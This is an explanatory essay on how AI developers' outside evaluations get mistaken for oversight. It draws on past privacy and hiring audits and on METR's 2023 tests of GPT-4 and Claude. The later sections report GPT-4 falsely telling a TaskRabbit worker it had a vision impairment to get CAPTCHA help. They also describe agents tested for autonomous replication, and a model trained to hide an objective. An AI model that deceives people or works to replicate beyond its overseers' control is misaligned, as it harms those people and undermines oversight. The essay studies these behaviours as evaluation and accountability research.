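# Safety-washing by AI developers: when outside evaluation is mistaken for oversight

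## What outside testing of AI companies is, and how it can be mistaken for oversight

Safety-washing means making an AI developer look safer, or better supervised, than it is. One way a company can do this is by publicising outside testing. It announces that an independent organisation examined its new model, and readers conclude that somebody is watching the company and would raise the alarm if something were wrong. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases the organisation had the model for a few days, saw only part of what it needed, and could not publish without the company's approval.

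Announcements of this kind will probably become more common. On 29 September 2026 President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that the document left open how those reviews should work. Auditors and evaluators do different jobs, so it matters a good deal which one a company uses.

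### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the best. When such a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests and risks. Outside testing tends to be reported there, in anything from a sentence to a full section. Some cards don't name the testers, Brundage and colleagues note, which makes it hard for anyone to ask them what they did.

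A third-party evaluation is a test or review of a model or company by an organisation that the developer does not control. The evaluator typically gives the model questions or tasks, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment or breaking into a practice network, and measures how it performs. An audit checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard, and the auditor has the access and independence needed to reach a verdict. Evaluations often have no such standard, so saying that a model "passed" one can be misleading.

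Oversight is a standing arrangement in which an outsider has the right to see what a company is doing, the right or duty to report on it, and some power over what happens next. Whether an outsider has these rights and powers is separate from how well it tests, so even excellent testing can happen without oversight.

"Outside testing" is looser than any of these terms. At a 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) at OpenAI, sorted the company's outside work into three kinds: a network of recruited red teamers, assessments by specialist bodies such as government institutes, and independent research that OpenAI supports (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). A company could truthfully call any of these independent input, but none of them is necessarily an audit.

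### Why outsiders test, and what companies may fairly keep back

A company that tests its own model also wants to release it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told the same workshop that companies write their own tests and then "grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators and so have a stake, add that close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts and that safety staff are pressed to sign off in time for a launch. Outsiders also bring knowledge the company may lack. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, similarly says that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, provide independent methods and supplement its expertise.

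Outside testing works at least some of the time. British and American government institutes have found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed. The science is still weak, and Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to learn much from a test about behaviour outside the tested setting. Still, a short, confidential test can make a model safer even if the public learns nothing from it. The problem arises when the company presents such a test as though it had informed the public.

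Developers also have real secrets to protect. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who visits several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Other details would help attackers, since knowing how a safety filter works makes it easier to get around. For tests of biological knowledge, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes sorting results by whether they can be made public, shared only with trusted experts or kept private, with wider sharing only where there is high confidence that it won't spread hazardous information.

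Information that AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters. Charnock and colleagues think that on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and interfaces that keep the model on the company's own servers can deal with most of the danger of sharing such information, and they may be right. Even a good reason for withholding information rarely justifies hiding that it was withheld.

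### What separates a test from oversight

Most outside evaluators get black-box access, meaning they send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, or the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access is full access to the model. The level of access matters most when a model or a company might be hiding something. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

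Their own experiments found that the most useful kind of access depends on what is being tested. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what the auditors could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. For catching lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer was crucial, and seeing more layers added little. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the answer to one question as the answer to another. For measuring whether small classifiers treat two groups alike, more queries and more computing power helped more than a deeper view did. So black-box access doesn't by itself discredit a test, but it limits what the public can conclude from it. Such a test can show that a model does something dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can't.

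Information about the model, such as what went into its training and what the company's own tests found, also matters. OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator of frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an attestation is useful, but it relies on the company's word.

Short deadlines also limit outside testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that two outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. NPR found in a disclosure by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model and cut its plans to fit, but then got four. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or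 rerun the ones that failed.

An outside evaluator can learn something in a week. SecureBio had access to pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran its question sets and longer practical tasks, and three specialists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. They found that it mostly refused dangerous requests but that rewording could weaken the refusals. SecureBio also stated that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. Someone who hears only that a biosecurity organisation tested GPT-5.5 might well assume that this was the main thing it tested.

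Whoever sets the scope of an outside test decides what the public can learn from it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, defined what it would examine, and may have been able to veto bad results. A narrow scope can also mislead when nobody intends it to. Most outside work on frontier AI examines models, and comparatively little examines how companies make decisions, so a good result for a model provides almost no evidence about whether the company would act on a bad one.

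An evaluator's silence about a developer is informative only if the evaluator was free to publish. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. In October 2026 Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Both kinds of firm would appear in a press release as independent evaluators. SecureBio, by contrast, lets developers point out confidential business information but does not let them remove unfavourable findings.

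A right to publish is still weaker than a duty to report. An evaluator with only the right may stay quiet for a good reason, or because it wants the company to invite it back, and outsiders can't tell which. SecureBio has a sound policy of publishing its own reports where it judges disclosure appropriate, but it could change that policy at any time.

An evaluator may persuade a developer to fix a fault or postpone a launch, but only if the developer is willing to listen. If the public believes the evaluator could have stopped the release, it will take the release as a sign that the evaluator approved.

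A test before release is also not continuing supervision. Brundage and colleagues describe current assessments as snapshots and say that companies often update their systems without letting outsiders assess them again. Companies can also end voluntary access. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

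Finally, outside evaluators may depend on the companies they test, most obviously for money but also in other ways. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR quotes its disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products incentivize "a cordial relationship". Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, which it named as its first "embedded" evaluator (one with access like an employee's), and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These ties don't prove that anyone softened a finding, but they give readers a reason to want the evidence as well as the conclusion.

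### One sentence, two arrangements

In an invented example, a frontier developer called Larkfield is about to release a model and invites Tern, a small non-profit, to test it for two days under a confidentiality agreement. Tern's two testers get black-box access to a three-week-old version, and Larkfield asks them to test only its hacking ability. Half their tests crash on the first day. On the second day, the model breaks into one of four practice systems. The testers suspect that it would do better with better tools, but they have run out of time. They send Larkfield a memo. Larkfield releases the model on schedule and writes in the system card that "an independent organisation tested the model before release."

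That is true. It would be just as true if Tern had spent three months at Larkfield with the model's internals, the training records and the staff, had chosen its own questions, had measured the company against a published standard, and had then printed a verdict that Larkfield could not edit. A reader who pictures the audit when only the trial took place will probably believe:

- that Tern tested the version now on sale
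- that it looked for the dangers the reader has in mind, biological weapons for instance
- that it finished
- that it was satisfied (it never said so, and the memo leans the other way)
- that it would have told the public about anything alarming
- that Larkfield would have held the model back on Tern's word
- that Tern is still keeping an eye on the model
- that Tern had nothing to lose by being blunt

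The belief that Tern would have spoken up may do the most harm, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and a thorough test would find such a flaw half the time. If the tester is free to publish and certain to do so, hearing no bad news should lower the reader's estimate to about 11% (0.10 ÷ 0.90). If the test is instead a two-day trial that would find one such flaw in twenty, silence should lower the estimate only to about 19%, even with full freedom to publish. Under the confidentiality agreement, the reader hears nothing regardless of what Tern found, so the estimate should stay at 20%. The reader might still lower it slightly, assuming Larkfield quietly fixed whatever Tern reported, but that relies on trust in Larkfield that the reader could have had without Tern's test.

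### Three ways to mislead, and the word for them

Larkfield's statement misleads by omission. Larkfield could fix this by adding that Tern had two days, tested an older version of the model, tested only for hacking, and had no right to publish. If Larkfield had written that Tern "audited" or "approved" the model, the statement would have been false, and anyone with the contract and the memo could have shown it.

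The public can also mistake testing for oversight without any encouragement. Larkfield might publish every one of those limits and still find newspapers reporting that a watchdog had cleared the model. Financial auditors face what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their job as more limited. Similarly, METR had to explain in 2024 that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. Such a belief can arise without anyone being at fault, but a company or an evaluator that notices the mistake, benefits from it and lets it stand has moved some way towards misleading by omission.

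The word "safety-washing" descends from "greenwashing". Jay Westerveld, who coined the older term, had in mind hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and saved on laundry. "Ethics-washing" came in between. In 2019 Google set up an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it nine days later amid criticism of its membership, and for many commentators that episode raised the charge. A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Safetywashing*, proposed the new word for people who portray their projects as friendlier to AI safety than they are, though a commenter recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, defined it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this isn't so. (The paper *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the word for something else, improvements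 in a model's general capabilities that researchers present as progress on safety.)

Part of Vaintrob's worry was that a company that gets credit for safety without doing the work has less reason to do it. One commenter on the post objected that people could use the word "safety-washing" to attack companies whose approach they simply don't prefer. The commenter argued that anyone can measure an oil company's emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. That objection seems right about much of what companies call safety research. It is weaker against claims about outside testing, because people can ask how many days an evaluator had, which version it saw, and who could remove sentences from its report without having a theory of AI safety.

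## What earlier audits and trust seals showed

Companies advertised outside checks long before anyone tested an AI model for dangerous abilities. Some of the best-known disputes over such checks concern a privacy seal for websites, the privacy assessments that the US government made Facebook obtain, and an audit that a hiring-software company commissioned. In each case somebody did check something, so these cases resemble today's AI evaluations more than outright fraud would.

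### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Starting in 1997, TRUSTe, which began as a non-profit, let websites display its seal if they met its privacy requirements. Microsoft and eBay displayed it. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

TRUSTe charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. According to Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), it had a small staff and relied mainly on sites' own statements and users' complaints. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

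To test the seal, Edelman looked up about half a million of the most popular websites in the records of SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed sites' programs to check them for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

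Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A more serious objection to his study is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. The rules for TRUSTe's website seal did not limit how much email a site sent or prohibit spyware, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study partly for this reason. It added that it refused a seal to 12% of applicants and required every successful applicant to change something first. But it also wrote that it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

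Edelman answered that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That seems right, since few of them can have known that the seal did not cover spyware. He also cites a study by LaRose and Rifon, who read the privacy policies of 200 sites and found that the certified ones allowed more invasive data collection. That result is harder for TRUSTe to dismiss, because privacy policies were what it certified.

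The seal also didn't always mean that TRUSTe had reviewed a company recently. TRUSTe told the public that it recertified members every year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013 (*In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, 2015). The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit. In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to a settlement that required it to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting how and when it certified companies.

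TRUSTe said it had missed less than 10% of its reviews, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges*. The FTC did not allege that the unreviewed sites had mistreated anyone's data. But visitors could not tell whether a site's review was up to date, so the lapses made every seal slightly less reliable.

### Why a cheap seal attracts the wrong companies

Edelman attributes his result to adverse selection. This happens when people know something about themselves that the other side doesn't, and an offer attracts the ones it should keep out as a result. Bad drivers, for example, may want more car insurance than good ones.

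A privacy seal does little for a well-known, honest shop whose customers already trust it. It is much more useful to a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses, because careful visitors would otherwise stay away. A strict check would force that site to reform or go without the seal, but if the check is lax, both sites can have the seal, and the one selling addresses has more reason to pay for it.

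By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By Edelman's counts, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this would be 97.5% confident in a popular site before seeing the seal and 94.6% confident afterward.

The problem also grew over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 did. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in the 1990s, so he used their later behaviour instead. The rise therefore reflects which sites joined and can't show whether old members got worse. The founders were reputable companies that hoped to head off regulation, and later members benefited from the founders' good name.

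A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and examined them in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's sample (about 1%) failed, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be chance. The stricter checks were also slow. BBBOnLine issued 631 privacy certificates in all, built up a backlog, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

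Adverse selection applies only loosely to frontier AI, because a weak seal has few companies to sort: there are only a handful of frontier developers, and most already invite outside testers. It seems likelier that a developer picks among evaluators. If the press treats all evaluators alike, the company with the most to hide has the most reason to choose the evaluator that asks for the least access. This is a conjecture, but it follows from the same incentives.

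### Do people notice how strong a check is?

TRUSTe's seal survived, although in theory a worthless seal should disappear as visitors learn to ignore it and sites stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that a seal can benefit from its early reputation for years because some users learn slowly and others never do. He points out that a site can test whether the seal affects sales by showing it to only some visitors, and hundreds of firms kept renewing. He also cites Baye and Morgan, who found that merchants with seals on comparison-shopping sites could charge more without losing customers.

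Experiments with AI labels have had more mixed results. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) combined interviews with 12 people and a survey of a census-representative sample of 302. A certification label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal.

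The second result suggests that people judge a seal by who issued it, which tells them little about how thoroughly the issuer checked. Neither result establishes that people can tell a strong certification from a weak one, which matters because higher trust is a mistake only if the check doesn't support it. To test whether they can, researchers could describe the same AI system and evaluator to all participants, tell half that the evaluator had two days and the other half that it had three months with full access, and see whether trust differed between the groups.

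These experiments also differ from how people encounter frontier developers' claims. Survey participants see a label and rate a system, whereas a developer's claim is usually a sentence in a long system card, and most people encounter it only through a journalist's paraphrase, if at all. Legislators and investors read such claims too, and a sample of the general public is weak evidence of how they react.

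### PwC's assessments of Facebook

A check required by law also covers companies that would not have volunteered for it. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and agreed to have an independent professional assess its privacy programme every two years. FTC officials made ambitious claims about such assessments. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, quotes the head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau saying that auditors would come in and make sure companies were keeping their privacy commitments.

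The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were operating with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. During those two years, Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on Facebook users. A professor's quiz app had attracted nearly 300,000 people and also collected data about their friends, so the leak may have affected 87 million people. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) reported that the public copy of the assessment did not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about the leak. More than half of the copy's 54 pages were completely blacked out.

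PwC's method makes the result less surprising. Gray explains that Facebook and Google both chose a form of review called an attestation. Managers write down assertions about their company's privacy programme and list the controls (policies and procedures) that support them. The assessor then looks for evidence that the controls exist and work. In 2015 Facebook had nine assertions and 61 controls. Managers also choose the criteria, and Gray cites a security expert who compared a similar certification to a high jumper designing the bar. Auditors use "test" for anything from a technical trial to an interview with an employee, and Gray couldn't tell how demanding PwC's tests were because the reports were redacted. Even demanding tests of the listed controls will tend to miss a risk that managers overlooked or left off the list.

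In a complaint against Facebook, the Department of Justice (2019) alleged that when app developers broke the company's rules, its response depended partly on how much money they brought in. The department also alleged that Facebook never told its assessor, PwC, about this. If so, PwC was assessing Facebook's rules without knowing how the company enforced them.

The FTC had ordered PwC's assessment of Facebook but was unsure what it covered. Emails obtained by EPIC (2018), a privacy group, show FTC staff asking afterwards about the companies Facebook had acquired. PwC explained that it had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. It addressed this explanation to Facebook, "our client", which passed it on to the FTC in letters (Facebook, 2015).

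In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. According to the FTC (2019), the order requires the assessor to gather its own facts and not rely mainly on managers' assertions. It also bars Facebook from misleading the assessor and lets the FTC remove the assessor. The first assessment under the new order found gaps and weaknesses, according to MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. But PwC's last assessment under the old order had also faulted Facebook, as The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reported. By then the scandal was more than a year old, so public attention, and not only the new terms, probably made a difference.

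### The expectation gap

Part of the problem is what financial auditing calls the expectation gap, in which the public expects more of an audit than the auditor means to give. An auditor tests samples and gives an opinion, with "reasonable" rather than absolute assurance, that the accounts contain no misstatement large enough to matter to someone relying on them. A competent audit can miss a well-hidden fraud, and a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt.

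In 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what it believes they deliver into three parts: public expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet, professional standards that require too little, and auditors' failure to meet existing standards. Explaining audits better to the public helps only with the unreasonable expectations.

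Facebook users' expectations don't seem unreasonable, since they came from the regulator. Gray cites a 2012 letter in which the FTC promised that the auditor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had adequately protected users' information. Hoofnagle argues in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* that many people in policy wrongly believe such assessments are as rigorous as formal audits, and that this confusion lets both the FTC and the companies promote them as effective. Most of the gap between what users expected and what they got, then, came from what the assessment required.

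If an evaluator misses a dangerous ability in an AI model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did poor work or did exactly what it had agreed to do, because there is rarely an agreed standard for judging its work.

### HireVue and the ORCAA audit

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded interviews and games. After critics accused it of bias, it hired ORCAA, the consultancy of Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) recounts that HireVue issued a press release in January 2021 quoting ORCAA's finding that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

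ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, and states that this "was not a comprehensive audit". ORCAA did not look at the custom assessments that HireVue builds for particular employers. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, an outside researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the system might fail them, then worked with HireVue on a list of remedies. It relied on HireVue to report which remedies were in place. According to The Markup, ORCAA did not examine the code or the data behind the algorithms.

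The audit prompted an analysis showing that HireVue's software set aside some ethnic groups' answers for human review more often than others', mainly because the answers were very short. HireVue changed how it handled very short answers, and the difference disappeared.

HireVue also had a fair defence. It told The Markup that the press release had named the specific scenario, that anyone could read the report, that ORCAA had asked to study a single use, and that it had put no limits on ORCAA's access. But HireVue's chief data scientist called the chosen use representative, although ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* noted that readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could open the report, which also weakens the claim that anyone could read it.

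Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) added to the confusion by linking the change to the audit in its headline, although HireVue had begun removing facial analysis before the audit started.

ORCAA bears some responsibility as well. Its first main finding, the one HireVue quoted, is broad and doesn't mention early-career candidates. ORCAA ends the report by calling the decision to commission an audit evidence that HireVue "cares about issues of fairness and bias". The audit's limits are stated in the report, but few people read all eight pages. An evaluator that wants the public to know the limits of an audit should put them in the sentence the company is most likely to quote.

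### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu gave the general problem a name in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They argue that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, can be worse than merely uninformative: it gives false assurance that a company is obeying laws and norms, and so can provide cover for harmful or even illegal practices. For an audit to mean something, in their view, four things need to be settled:

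- who conducts it, with what qualifications and what access to data
- what it covers, including the people and institutions around the algorithm
- why it is happening, whether to check a narrow legal rule or a broader ethical aim
- how the auditor decides what counts as good enough

TRUSTe failed mainly on the last of these questions, and PwC on the second and fourth. ORCAA answered the second question well in its report, but people still misread the result. So a good audit also needs some control over how the company describes it.

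In early AI audits, the company under review chose and paid the auditor, as companies had already done in other kinds of audits. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of audits of companies' environmental and social records. Rumman Chowdhury, who had founded an auditing firm, told The Markup that she had turned down audits because the companies wanted to review her findings before publication.

Making audits compulsory has not solved this so far. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for all public audits up to early November 2024 and could find only 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

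Where audits are voluntary, criticizing a company for overselling one can also discourage others from commissioning them. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem their client couldn't fix, leaving the company unable to plead ignorance. HireVue had no obligation to hire ORCAA, and a rival that commissioned no audit couldn't be criticized for misdescribing one. Critics would do well to focus on what a company claims about its audit, while giving the company some credit for having had one.

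## The tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 and the evaluator's correction in 2024

In early 2023 a small team named ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people came to believe that it had audited them, but unlike in the HireVue case, there had been no audit. The team, led by Beth Barnes, was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. In December 2023 it became a separate organisation named METR, and in 2024 it published a correction.

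### What ARC Evals tested

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wanted to know whether a model could keep itself going without human help, an ability they call "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has this ability if it can make money, spend it on more computing power, install itself on new machines, and notice when a plan is failing and try another. It need not be able to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the developer, since a person might leak or steal them first. Such a system would be hard to limit because it might run for years as thousands or millions of copies.

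A language model only produces text, so the team built agents around it. A small program gave the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model wrote out one of the actions, the program carried it out and added the outcome to the model's prompt, and the model chose again. Most of the agents could also browse the web and hand parts of a job to new copies of themselves.

Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude 1.3, the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. The hardest included stealing a Harvard student's login with a fake email (the student had agreed to this) and retraining another language model to handle longer texts. All 12 were meant to be easier than replicating in the real world, so a system that could replicate should pass most of them.

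The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the fake-email task, one GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions but researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student, and tailored the email to them. The agent also refused ten times to continue. Each time, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as agreement, because the team was measuring the model's ability rather than its willingness. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate on their own.

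The best-known episode comes from the tests before GPT-4's release. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

The model had more help than this suggests. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview published by the magazine Asterisk in June 2023, Barnes explained that the team had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as its browser and followed its instructions. Barnes thought this hardly affected the conclusions, because other people were about to build the missing tools, and by June they had.

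### What the tests could not show

ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 before its release. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of a particular task. Without it, an evaluator may mistake trained behavior for an inability, because developers train their models to refuse some requests or to claim they can't carry them out. To compensate, the team sometimes had a person pick the best of several actions the model proposed, or correct an invented fact to see whether the model could then finish the task. Barnes called some of these fixes "hacks". They were a sensible precaution, but they could only repair failures that the team noticed and knew how to fix.

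The team also had no access to the final version of GPT-4 before its release. It tested several earlier versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that the final one could process more text at once and was better at solving problems, both of which were relevant to the result.

OpenAI stated both limits in the system card. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement of the risky emergent capabilities" of the released model. By the company's own account, then, ARC had not cleared GPT-4, and OpenAI released the model before anyone had reliably judged this risk.

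ARC Evals later tested several agents, two of which ran on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, and these also failed the hard tasks (Kinniment et al.). This filled one gap in the earlier testing, but the team still had not fine-tuned any of the models, and it expected that fine-tuning could produce substantially more competent agents. It warned that its results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model" and gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

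The sample was also small. In the 48 runs, each agent attempted each task once, with the models set to always give their most likely answer. A model that could do a task one time in five might easily appear unable to do it.

### How the description changed

In the system card, OpenAI described ARC's work as "a preliminary model evaluation" and counted it as part of its red teaming. It conceded in a footnote that people might misunderstand the term "red team". It said it was working on clearer language, partly to avoid "false assurances", but kept the term for simplicity. Anthropic's comment on its own work with the team was mostly about the effort involved, which had included "significant science and engineering support" from the company. In these descriptions, neither company claimed that anyone had audited a model.

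People at ARC were, if anything, more modest. In an online discussion of GPT-4's launch, one of Barnes's colleagues wrote that the evaluations did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities and that it was best to see them as practice. The press paid more attention to the CAPTCHA episode, which Gizmodo and Fox Business both covered, than to the lack of fine-tuning access.

Other people gave the tests more weight than OpenAI or ARC had:

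- In the discussion of the launch in March 2023, a commenter defending ARC wrote that OpenAI would have released GPT-4 anyway "unless ARC found something super dangerous". The commenter took for granted that a bad result would have stopped the release.
- In June 2023, Asterisk's interviewer asked Barnes how her team would decide to tell a company, "No, you can't release this." A later question was about her ideal "auditing regime".
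- By May 2024, many people in AI safety believed that METR regularly saw models before release, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch.
- Giving What We Can, which advises donors, told readers that the team had early access to GPT-4 and Claude "to assess them for safety" and had "determined" that they could not take fairly basic steps towards replicating. The wording dates from after the team's change of name.
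- In March 2026 the website Longterm Wiki stored a copy of that donor page under a summary of its own. The summary credited METR with helping to inform companies' release decisions and with supporting independent "auditing".

The wiki's summary may have been partly true by 2026, because METR was working more closely with developers by then, but the donor page beneath it describes only the 2023 tests.

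Giving What We Can put its strongest phrase, about "fairly basic steps", in quotation marks and linked it to ARC Evals' own website. Yet Barnes told Asterisk in June 2023 that models could already do "a bunch of the basic components" of making money, getting resources and copying themselves to a server. The two statements can both be true, since a model might do some of the parts without being able to put them together. But a donor who read only the first would be more reassured than Barnes seems to have been.

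### METR's correction

METR's 2024 post, "Clarifying METR's Auditing Role", opened by addressing the confusion over whether METR was an auditor. METR wrote that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight, and that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation, which other organisations could then use to conduct audits. It gave several reasons why the 2023 work fell short of an audit.

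The tests were informal pilots, or research collaborations. METR and the companies were trying out what an audit might involve, so they had no agreed standard for a model to pass or fail.

All of the testing took place under confidentiality agreements. METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, so outsiders could not count on hearing about a bad result. OpenAI did describe some of the findings in the GPT-4 system card, and the team published its long report in 2023.

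Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a decision to release a model. OpenAI might well have delayed GPT-4 if ARC had found that the model could copy itself across the internet, but it had not promised to, and ARC had no way to force a delay.

Finally, METR did not have the access it needed for a proper evaluation. On this point it quoted OpenAI's caveats about fine-tuning and the final version of GPT-4.

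METR therefore lacked every element of oversight. The GPT-4 system card had already disclosed the limited access, but its passage on ARC's tests did not mention the confidentiality agreement or what part, if any, the results would play in the release.

METR added that it would like to do formal third-party evaluations if companies or governments gave it access. It had no such arrangements at the time.

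### Too few evaluators, or too little access?

The correction soon came up in an argument about Anthropic. In October 2024 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have in place before it trains or releases more dangerous models. A critic complained in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the important decisions rested almost entirely with the chief executive and one other officer. The critic wrote that strong third-party auditing would have been more ambitious.

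An Anthropic employee replied that no third party seemed able to do such an audit, and cited METR's post as evidence. The employee pointed out that Anthropic had promised to seek outside experts' feedback and to fund new evaluators, but called an outside audit "a fabricated option" for the time being, meaning a choice that doesn't exist. METR had written the post to keep companies from getting credit for oversight they didn't have, and the employee used it to explain why that oversight was missing.

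The critic answered that METR had complained about confidentiality and access, and had said it was keen to try. Anthropic could show METR its models before release, give it better access and let it publish.

Then a METR staff member joined in and conceded part of Anthropic's case. METR was short of people and couldn't promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice. It also didn't want to discourage others from starting rival organisations, or to "accidentally safety-wash". The staff member said the 2024 post was meant to correct the idea that METR officially oversaw all the companies and "would tell us if anything really concerning was happening". But the staff member thought the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity, and that it would be misleading to conclude that Anthropic was eager for oversight but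 couldn't find anyone to provide it.

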